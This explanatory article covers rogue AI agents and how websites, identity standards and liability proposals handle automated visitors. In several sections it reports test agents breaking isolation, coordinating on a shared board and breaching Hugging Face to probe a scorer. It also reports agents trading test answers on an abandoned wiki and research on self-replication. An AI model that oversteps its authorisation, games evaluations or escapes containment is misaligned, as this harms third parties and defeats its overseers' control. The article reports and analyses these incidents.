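# Erosion of trust in legitimate AI agents after rogue AI outbreaks

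## Rogue agents, legitimate agents and how websites tell software from people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. A traveller might ask one for a cheap train ticket, and the agent would open the railway's website, compare fares, fill in the form and pay. A counterparty is any website, platform, bank, merchant, person or other agent that an agent deals with, in this case the railway. The provider is the company that runs the agent service, such as OpenAI or Perplexity.

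Website owners have tried to tell people from software since the 1990s, mostly to keep out spam and bulk copying. AI agents make this harder because some software now acts for customers. If agents that nobody controls also became a lasting presence online, websites, banks and merchants might refuse all automated visitors or admit only those with a proven identity, and people who use agents honestly would be among those affected. Much of this is inferred from older cases, and some is conjecture. The documented evidence is fairly limited and dates mostly from 2026.

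### What makes an agent rogue

A legitimate agent acts for an identifiable person or organisation and stays within the authority they gave it. A rogue agent acts outside the control or authorisation of whoever deployed it, or has nobody in control of it. Some agents fit neither definition, such as one that a fraudster runs under a false name. It is plainly not legitimate, but it is not rogue either, because it does what its deployer wants. A shop that receives an order cannot tell which kind of agent sent it, and may not care.

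Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, argues similarly in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents in the 2026 incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured test environments. As defined here, though, the word does not imply a motive. An agent that pursues the goal its developers set, but by means they forbade, is rogue. The critics do have a point about remedies. If rogue agents come mainly from careless testing at a few companies, better security at those companies would probably do more good than new checks at every website.

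A rogue outbreak is a period in which many rogue agents persist online because they copy themselves, or new ones replace them, faster than anyone shuts them down. Suppose each rogue agent produces *b* working copies a day on average, defenders shut down a fraction *s* of the population each day, and people release *i* new rogue agents a day. The population *N* then changes by *i* + (*b* − *s*)*N* a day. If *b* is larger than *s*, the population grows exponentially. If *b* is smaller, the population settles at *i*/(*s* − *b*). With 50 releases a day and a difference of 0.1 between *s* and *b*, that is 500 agents. An outbreak can therefore continue even if the agents are bad at copying themselves, as long as careless or malicious people keep releasing them. A check that many rogue agents get past can still be worth having if it pushes *b* below *s*.

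### How an outbreak could start

RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits autonomous replication into four parts: copying out the model's weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there for long periods. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

A rogue agent may not need to escape, since a developer can publish a capable model's weights and strangers can then release it, carelessly or on purpose. Escape itself is harder to demonstrate. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reported in May 2026 that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had instructed several models in a controlled network to copy themselves to another machine, and that some succeeded. Palisade had planted the weaknesses for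 the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist outside the study, expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, because sending 100 gigabytes of weights across a network for each new copy is conspicuous.

A rogue agent has to deal with other parties when it obtains resources. In Gulf News, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, describes an agent finding a cloud company and starting to run on hardware its developer does not control. In his scenario, either the agent pays for the service itself or the people who pay do not know it is there, so nobody can unplug it. To rent a machine, honestly or otherwise, the agent needs money and an account, so at some stage it has to pass for a customer.

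To multiply, an agent repeats the same step for each copy. Copies could also run outside rented servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judge from experiments at Anthropic that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices. However, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the models that completed the whole sequence did so in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, and smaller models struggled to complete it.

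How easily a rogue agent can evade shutdown depends on where its copies are running. Once it identifies the account running them, a cloud company can close it. Copies on thousands of household devices are harder to stop because the devices have no common owner and cannot be switched off centrally, though Anthropic also expects copies to spread slowly there.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a work of forecasting fiction, is the fullest attempt to imagine the result. It rewrites *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of rapid AI progress, by assuming that rogue AIs spread from the middle of 2026. Ånestrand's definition of rogue AI is narrower than the one above, because he counts only systems that replicate themselves without human oversight. In his story, a developer releases an open model capable enough to do this. Some people deploy it without adequate safeguards, others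 give it starting funds and tell it to multiply, and about 100,000 instances are running by November 2026. He assigns 70% of them to earning money, 20% to cyberwarfare, 7% to miscellaneous goals and 3% to destruction. Many of those earning money still follow their deployers' instructions and pay into the deployers' accounts, but he classes them as rogue because nobody can restrain them. Early in 2027 a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the existing instances, and the rogue population reaches about a million.

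Governments in the scenario respond partly by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers very thoroughly, over the objections of companies that profit from renting to rogue AIs. Many countries also make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI. The checks hinder rogue AIs, but many get past them by hacking or by getting people to help through payment, persuasion, deception or coercion. Some acquire social security numbers through identity theft or invented personas. Ånestrand explains that most of these obstacles were designed with weaker models in mind.

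This is one forecaster's reasoned guess, not evidence of what identity checks would do, and its opening dates have passed without anyone reporting a population on that scale. It still raises the worry, which is hard to dismiss, that a check strict enough to burden every honest customer may still let through the more capable of the agents it is meant to stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working through ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit weaknesses in software, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board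 and looked for outside help. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation, spending six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. Both organisations study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they admit these agents were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small share of the activity. The counts are best read as good approximations.

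The agents' motive, if that is the right word, was a test score. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents read the board and declined to join, and a few noted that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

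Hugging Face could tell that software had attacked it but not whose software it was, and for some days OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", and it reported the matter to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed it publicly on 21 July. An internal OpenAI team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), this was one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

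An identity gate is any check that admits a visitor only after it proves who or what it is, or who vouches for it. Such a check probably would not have changed much here, because agents that break in bypass it. In Gulf News, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the episode to negligence. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

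### No lasting population so far

By November 2026 nobody had documented a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside their authorisation, so they were rogue under the definition above. They did not amount to an outbreak, because their activity declined as their test runs ended and OpenAI stopped the remaining runs once it understood what was happening.

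Other traces have turned up since. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Reuters reported in September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and volunteers soon found more such sites. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, rates the incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale that starts at 0. These cases add to the record of agents leaving their test environments, but they do not show agents continuing to run without a company's computers. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, which says that breaking in and breaking out have happened but full escape remains hypothetical.

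In October, Anthropic's position was that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists, according to a paraphrase in Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

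Rogue agents could exist without appearing in the public record. The German wiki activity took place in the spring but became public only in September, and agents that hid well would take longer to find. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that he would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs existed already, in a post reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026). He expected them to be ineffective and short-lived without human support, and he expected many more within a few years. His forecast of many more is conjecture, as is the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm could hold the internet with a lasting botnet within 6 to 12 months.

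### How a website judges a visitor

Well before any of this, website operators had a handful of ways to decide what sort of visitor they were dealing with.

The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself, for instance as a certain version of Chrome on Windows. Any program can send any string and nothing verifies it, so it reliably identifies only programs whose makers choose to be truthful.

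In 1994, Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that automated programs should leave alone. The file can also single out programs by name. Well-behaved operators program their software to follow it, but it can't block software that ignores it.

IP address reputation is harder to ignore. Every request comes from a numbered internet address, and security companies score addresses by past abuse and by whether they belong to a data centre or a household. These scores can be badly wrong for agents. A legitimate agent that runs on its provider's servers has a data-centre address, which looks suspicious. A rogue agent would have a household address if it ran on a hijacked television box or used a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through home connections.

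CAPTCHAs are tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights. Even a perfect CAPTCHA could not distinguish legitimate agents from rogue ones, because both are software and would fail.

Logging in shows that a visitor has the right password or device, and ties the visitor to an account that has a history and that the site can suspend. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the login looks to the site like the customer's own, whether the agent got the password from the customer or from a thief.

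The remaining evidence is a visitor's behaviour, such as how fast it clicks, in what order it opens pages and how often it comes back. Crude automation is easy to spot. Fortune reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. An agent that opens six pages in a real browser at an unhurried pace leaves much less evidence of automation, whoever sent it.

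These methods all classify visitors by where they come from, whether they are human or how they behave. An agent's legitimacy depends instead on whether an identifiable person or organisation authorised what it is doing. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key, would supply part of this information for agents that adopt it. Websites would still have to decide how to treat agents they cannot vouch for. Some people would refuse these agents until an operator with a proven identity takes responsibility for them. Others would treat a person's agent as that person, with the same access and liability. A third group would admit agents that present anonymous credentials, which prove cryptographically that an issuer approved the holder without revealing which approved holder it is.

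## Why websites turned AI agents away in 2025 and 2026

Websites were refusing AI software well before the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 became public. Those refusals are the baseline for judging how a rogue outbreak would affect legitimate agents, because they would exist without one. Most of them have to do with advertising, control over customers and ordinary account security.

### From crawlers to shopping agents

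The first AI programs that websites turned away in large numbers were crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. In 2025 the security company ImmuniWeb tested 1,807 major websites. According to Cybernews' *AI blockade*, 81 of 98 leading news sites were blocking AI bots, as were 43% of top banks and 36% of universities. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared robots.txt files and found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. These figures are a poor guide to how the same sites treat agents that act for a customer, since a university that blocks a training crawler may still allow an agent to book someone a campus tour.

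Retailers also began to refuse customers' agents in the second half of 2025. In August, Amazon added six more AI crawlers to those its robots.txt file disallows, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. By November the list included ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Scot Wingo, who founded a company that helps retailers adapt to AI agents, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be the internet's front door and would fight for that position for quite a while.

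eBay went further and wrote a ban into its contract with users. From 20 February 2026 its user agreement prohibited AI agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay had given permission, and its robots.txt file already included the line "Checkouts are strictly for human users", as Maruccia reports in *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas had predicted in Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) that every other retailer would do as eBay was doing, working with AI companies that agreed to a partnership and refusing the rest. For the largest retailers this was a fairly good forecast.

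### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms, send emails and shop, on 8 September 2026. Within about a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated Amazon's Conditions of Use.

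Amazon gave three reasons for turning Muse away, which Search Engine Journal examined in detail. Amazon said that Meta had never told it that Muse would use its shop, that Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses", and that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials", such as passwords.

Meta's documents support the complaint about identification. On launch day the company wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", and Muse operates a real browser, so its visits look like ordinary customer sessions. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying piece of text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon used robots.txt to bar 99 other agents from its whole site, but it could not have done the same with Muse, because Meta publishes no user-agent string for it. Amazon still told Muse's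 sessions apart from those of human shoppers, but it has not explained how, so it is unclear whether a smaller retailer could do the same.

The claim about credentials is harder to judge. Meta gives each user a virtual machine (a separate computer simulated in software) and keeps the user's passwords there. The AI model works with placeholders, and another component swaps in the real password as a request leaves the machine. If this description is accurate, Muse does store credentials, as Amazon suspected, but the model never receives them. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design as of 22 September, and Amazon had published no evidence that the design was unsafe. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon also objected that Muse can open account pages and order histories on a customer's instruction, and so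 may handle sensitive data without Amazon's knowledge.

Amazon also had money at stake. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, largely because people look at sponsored products while they browse. It has its own shopping agents too, including Buy for Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, an option Meta did not give Amazon. But Amazon's spokesperson held Meta to a stricter standard in The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), describing an opt-in requirement as normal practice for food delivery apps and travel agencies.

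Amazon relied on its terms of use partly because in August a federal appeals court had thrown out an order Amazon had won against another shopping agent, Perplexity's Comet. The block probably cost Amazon little money, because most people were using agents to research products and making the purchases themselves. If they later let agents do the buying, the agents could buy from other shops instead.

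### Yelp, Delta, eBay and others

In October, users of the agents Muse, Instinct, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Dots complained that tasks that used to work had begun to fail on sites including Cars.com and Amtrak. According to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge and TechCrunch, the review site Yelp admits only agents with a paid licence to its data, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts on security grounds.

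Infobae reported that Delta Air Lines was preventing AI agents from booking flights. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, however, Delta told TechCrunch that it had no integration through which outside agents could book, and did not confirm that it deliberately blocked any of them. An agent that fails to buy a ticket cannot easily tell whether it was blocked or the integration is missing.

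The fashion group Tapestry lets agents browse its brands' sites but not buy, mainly because it fears fraudulent purchases, according to ynet's *המרד נגד ה-AI*. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others. Zillow, a property site, permits certain agents but has acknowledged that its defences against bulk copying sometimes block them.

In November, Muse also lost access to eBay. One user had been receiving a daily list of watches for sale, with prices and condition notes, until Muse reported that the site had blocked it. eBay would not confirm any new restriction. Its spokesperson said the company was selective about outside companies, and that its reasons for restricting agents included unauthorised copying of data and its use for training. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) reports that she later said there was no blanket ban, and found access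 inconsistent as of 12 November. In some cases Muse sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings.

### Shopify and Walmart let agents in

Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, instead opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents. Since July 2025 its policy has required human review before an agent buys, and its current checkout tools let compatible agents submit an order once the buyer confirms it. The television shopping channels QVC and HSN treat agents as another way to sell and send their catalogues to OpenAI and Google.

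Walmart built its own connector for Meta's Muse agent, according to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves*. The connector, due to launch on 24 November, will let Muse search for products, fill a basket and, with the customer's permission, place an order. The agent gets its own profile within the customer's Walmart account, so its purchases appear separately from the customer's. The customer can choose to approve every purchase, let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50 or $200 without asking, or switch it off. Walmart can identify someone's usual brand of milk for the agent without sharing their full shopping history.

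Walmart's connector addresses most of Amazon's complaints, since Muse enters openly and stays within Walmart's limits. It is also an allowlist, which admits only parties that Walmart has named, and Meta got onto it through a commercial deal. An equally honest agent from an independent developer would have no such connector.

Retailers have had little reason to rush to admit or block AI agents, because agents have brought in so few orders. In the third quarter of 2026, Uber completed four rides that customers had ordered through outside assistants, according to Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta, dejó de poder* (2026). DoorDash counted several hundred such orders against a quarterly total of 993 million. A company that turns agents away therefore loses almost no business, but these policies could change quickly if agents began to bring in substantial sales.

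### Cloudflare's rules

Cloudflare filters traffic for more than 20% of web domains, so its default settings apply to many sites whose owners never made a decision about agents. On 1 July 2026 the company announced in *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) that it would sort AI traffic by what the software does. The Search category covers software that indexes a site to answer questions about it later. Training covers software that takes content to train or fine-tune a model. Agent covers software acting for a person, usually in real time, whether it fetches a page for a chatbot, as ChatGPT-User does, or operates a browser, as Claude can.

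According to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*, website owners can choose to block each category of AI traffic on every page, only on pages with advertisements, or not at all. Software with several purposes must satisfy the rules for all of them, so an owner who blocks training may also block Googlebot, which Cloudflare classes as both a search and a training crawler.

For domains that join Cloudflare from 15 September, the new defaults block the training and agent categories on pages with advertisements but allow search. Owners can change the setting. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* notes that the defaults put tools for comparing products in direct conflict with the sites they need to read.

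Cloudflare also stopped letting "verified" bots in by default. Operators earn this status by representing themselves honestly and not abusing their access. Since July, a verified bot has gotten in only if the site's owner allows its category. Unverified bots are still blocked by default.

Suppose someone starts a recipe site on Cloudflare and keeps these default settings. A verified search crawler can read every recipe. A verified agent can open only the pages without advertisements, even when a user has asked it to find a recipe. If Cloudflare recognises an unverified agent as a bot, it blocks the agent from every page.

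A platform may also run agents for thousands of customers, and a website might trust the platform but not every customer. Lee and Becker propose that each request name the operator behind it, so that a website owner's decision to allow that operator would hold even when the request passes through other companies. They concede that this kind of trust may extend only to "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

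### Four motives

Advertising and customer relations explain Cloudflare's default and probably much of Amazon's policy. Yelp belongs in the same group because it sells the data that agents would otherwise read for free. eBay mostly belongs there too. It says it wants to preserve the experience that buyers and sellers expect, and it is negotiating with possible partners, which suggests that it objects more to agents using its site without a deal than to agents in general.

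JPMorgan, Schwab and Tapestry cite security or fraud, as does Amazon in its complaint about credentials. A company may also worry about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. JPMorgan's finance chief has warned that customers who share their login details could be responsible for what an agent does with them. These concerns are the closest to a fear of rogue agents, but the companies are mostly worried about fraudsters or about a customer's own agent mishandling a password.

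Server load is the oldest reason for turning bots away. Allyn (2024) reports in *Artificial intelligence web crawlers are running amok* that developers created robots.txt because crawlers were crashing servers and driving up website owners' bills. Cloudflare still cites load as a reason for restricting AI crawlers, but none of the retailers or travel companies above cited it for refusing personal agents. The small number of orders placed by agents suggests that load is a minor issue for now, though an agent may open dozens of pages before it buys anything, or buy nothing.

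Many refusals are accidents. Walmart's checks for human visitors have interrupted Muse even though the two companies are partners, and Walmart says it did not intend this. Zillow's defences sometimes interrupt agents that Zillow permits. Users on Reddit report that Google has cited "suspicious activity" when blocking some accounts that use Muse. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluation company EquiStamp, explains that websites built these systems against scammers and hackers, and that agents trigger them too. It isn't clear whether Delta, Cars.com and Amtrak decided to refuse anyone.

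The right remedy depends on why a site turns agents away. Better identification would help agents that old defences block by accident, and it might reassure a company worried about fraud. It would not help where a site refuses agents because they don't look at advertisements.

### Did the rogue-agent incidents play a part?

None of the companies above publicly gave the attack on Hugging Face, or any other rogue-agent incident, as a reason for tightening access. The reports about them also don't mention any security agency advising websites to do so. Several of the most important restrictions came too early for the incidents to have caused them. Amazon was refusing AI crawlers in August 2025, eBay's ban dates from February 2026, and Cloudflare announced its rules about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

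The refusals of September to November are harder to explain because they followed both the attack and the arrival of Muse and its competitors. The new products seem the more likely cause, since they sent agents to shops that agents had rarely visited before, and Amazon's complaints are specifically about how Muse behaves. But companies' stated reasons are imperfect evidence, and they do not rule out that the attack also had an influence. A company worried about its advertising would rather talk about security, and a manager who had read about Hugging Face in July might have been quicker to block an unidentified agent in September without ever mentioning the attack.

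The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, came closest to reacting. In October The Verge showed that a user could have Muse hold items on the site by repeatedly adding them to a basket, which could keep them from other shoppers. The RealReal updated its bot protection after the report. Muse was doing what its user asked, so it was not rogue. The case suggests that a site will tighten its defences once someone demonstrates a problem there. It is weaker evidence that a retailer would react to an attack on someone else, especially a platform for sharing AI models, which has little in common with most retailers.

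Better evidence of lost trust would come from a site with no advertisements and no competing agent, such as a public library or a land registry. If it began refusing even identified agents soon after an incident, and gave the incident as its reason, commercial motives probably wouldn't explain the refusal. It would be much harder to tell commercial motives from lost trust at a large retailer during an outbreak, because a company that already wanted rival agents off its site could give the rogue agents as its reason.

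## The case for admitting only identified agents

A shop that turns agents away for fear of fraud often does not know who sent them or who would pay for any damage they did. Supporters of identity requirements want agents to provide this information before they are admitted. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators, worry most about what happens after an attack: "Parties harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse". They propose linking agents' actions to registered records of what each agent is and whom it acts for.

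Most of these proposals would not require identification everywhere. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they want stricter checks for more consequential actions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that payment services could limit how often an agent without an ID makes requests, but should still let it in. Requiring identification is therefore easiest to defend when agents open accounts, spend money or contact strangers, and much harder to defend when they only read public information such as train times.

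### What the identity would contain

A provider's name is not enough to identify an agent, because one provider serves many customers. Chan and colleagues would give a separate ID to each instance, which is roughly one conversation or task with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if a malicious web page has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and link to facts about the instance, such as documentation of its model, past incidents and the IDs of any agents it has created.

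Together, the main proposals cover the provider, the model or system, the person or firm behind the agent, the scope of its authority, and a contact who can shut it down. The merchant does not need to see all of this. In Hadfield and colleagues' design, a registry holds the details and the agent presents a pseudonymous number that works like a licence plate. A merchant could ignore the number, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for specific details before accepting a large payment. If the agent caused harm, the registry could trace the number to a legally responsible person.

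### Buying a train ticket

A traveller who asks an agent to find a cheap ticket to Chicago for Friday could paste her card number into the chat and tell the agent to stick to a budget, but then only the agent's reliability would protect her money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer method that extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and grant apps limited permissions.

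The traveller first signs in with an identity provider, a company that vouches for who she is. It issues an ID token, a digitally signed statement about her. Her agent's provider registers the agent there too, which produces a second token describing the agent. She then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets limits: one ticket, from this railway, for at most $80, before midnight. The delegation token can also specify where the railway can check whether she has withdrawn permission.

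The railway's software could do little with the word "cheap." South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to control an agent on their own, so they suggest that an AI model translate them into precise rules, which the user reviews before they take effect.

The agent could pay through Google's Agent Payments Protocol. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes the protocol. The traveller's instruction becomes a signed "intent mandate". When the agent finds a ticket for $72, she approves it by signing a "cart mandate" for that purchase. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the ticket meets her conditions exactly.

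The railway now checks that the signatures are genuine, that the delegation token is still valid and names this traveller and this agent, and that $72 is within the limit. It should also check that nobody has used the approval before. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate usable only once, so a thief who copies one cannot buy a second ticket with it.

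Many services currently record an agent's actions as if the user had performed them, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls impersonation. A railway could instead record both the traveller and the agent. If the agent malfunctions and tries to buy the same ticket every few seconds, the railway can reject the extra orders and report the agent's ID to its provider. The provider can then stop that instance without closing the traveller's account.

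*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that services have to apply the limits in these records, so an $80 cap has no effect if the railway doesn't check it. Withdrawing permission is also difficult once an agent has passed parts of a task to other agents, because the withdrawal may not reach all of them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations each credential allows. Even a perfect set of tokens shows only that the traveller gave permission. If she authorised the purchase in advance, a malicious web page could still steer the agent to a worse ticket that costs less than $80.

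### Someone to hold liable

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law can't hold anyone accountable for an agent's harm until the agent that caused it has been identified. This is harder than identifying a person, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare agent identification to licence plates, which connect a car to a driver. They expect merchants to be more willing to deal with agents when the merchants know whom to pursue if something goes wrong, much as passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car when a ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity.

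*IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical telephone fraud. A user tells an agent to run a scam, and it creates several more agents, through different providers, to make the calls. The telephone company has recorded each caller's ID, which links back to the original agent, so police can follow the links to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might find the same person through internet companies' records, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

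Merchants may still accept an unidentified agent's money if the sale is profitable. To address a similar problem with advanced AI models, Hadfield (2026) proposes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the law require developers to register their models and penalise commercial buyers who fail to check the registration. The law already penalises employers who fail to check a worker's right to work. Applying Hadfield's rule to agents would give merchants a reason to check IDs even when checking costs them sales.

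Liability does little to deter a fraudster with no assets, and it cannot deter a rogue agent when no person or company is responsible for it. It should deter large AI companies more, and the best-documented rogue agents so far came from one of them. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that the attack on Hugging Face was eventually traced to OpenAI, but they worry more about future attackers who cover their tracks.

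### An identity worth keeping

The threat of losing an identity can deter abuse if that identity takes time or money to build up. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's share of the web "a deterrent with teeth". According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a service can lose that status for carelessness as well as dishonesty, for example if it leaves known security holes unpatched or an attacker takes over its internet addresses. A provider that wants to keep its status therefore has a reason to secure its agents.

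Suppose an abusive operator gains *G*, the chance of getting caught is *p*, and losing the identity costs *L*. Abuse pays if *G* is greater than *pL*. With a gain of $1,000 and a 20% chance of getting caught, the identity has to be worth more than $5,000 to deter the abuse. But *L* cannot be much more than the cost of getting a new identity that works equally well. If that costs $50, the risk of losing the identity won't deter the operator.

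A provider with millions of customers cannot easily start again under another name, so the threat of removal should work fairly well on established companies. It works less well on a rogue agent that expects its provider to shut it down soon anyway. It may also be hard to carry out against the largest providers, because removing one would cut off all its honest customers, and websites would lose their business. Separate IDs for each instance would help, since a site could block one customer's agent and keep serving the rest.

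*L* also depends on what an agent gains from trusted status. Cloudflare's verified status no longer guarantees admission, and if most sites refuse even verified agents, providers have less to lose.

### Cutting off money and computers

Rogue agents need resources to survive, above all computing power. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "resource constraint thesis" and proposes companies owned by people and run by AI agents, so that authorities can find and seize the agents' assets. Identity gates apply the same reasoning. If cloud companies, banks and payment services refuse agents that nobody is responsible for, a rogue agent will find it harder to earn money and rent computers to copy itself onto. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

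In the earlier example of an outbreak, the rogue population settled at 500. If identity checks slowed copying enough to widen the gap between the shutdown and copying rates from 0.1 to 0.2, it would settle at 250. If the threat of liability also made developers careful enough to halve the number of releases, it would settle at 125. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much identity checks would slow copying.

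Some rogue agents could avoid identity checks by running on household devices or paying people to open accounts. Hadfield and colleagues worry about cryptocurrency, which requires no identification and whose payments are irreversible. They warn that very strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards it. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person authorises it, but someone with a model's weights could probably train it to stop refusing.

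### More access for recognised agents

Identifying agents could also let websites offer them more than they do now. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "agent channels", separate entrances with simpler pages and higher request limits. If malicious text began spreading from one agent to another, a site could close the agent entrance and keep serving people through the ordinary one. This would be especially useful in a rogue outbreak, though it wouldn't stop agents that used the ordinary entrance.

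Cloudflare took a step towards this in August 2025, when it began recognising cryptographically signed requests from ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser so that website owners could treat them differently from unknown bots (Lee, *The age of agents*). Walmart's planned connector for Muse would go further.

A detailed identity might also prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal as if it were the doctor. The agent can read only text, so its diagnosis leaves out a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that some information was missing. If the agent had identified itself and its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

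### What supporters have to assume

Supporters have to assume that most rogue agents cannot get a valid identity. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and 100 of them are rogue, which is far more than anyone has observed. If 90% of the legitimate agents have an identity but only 10% of the rogue ones do, the site admits 810 legitimate agents and 10 rogue ones, so about 1 in 82 is rogue. If half the rogue agents have an identity, about 1 in 17 of the admitted agents is rogue. Either way, the site turns away 90 legitimate agents, many of which would probably belong to people who run open models on their own computers.

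A rogue agent could get in without forging an ID by stealing one from a legitimate agent or borrowing one from a willing person. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to an owner's reputation to discourage lending, but they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent.

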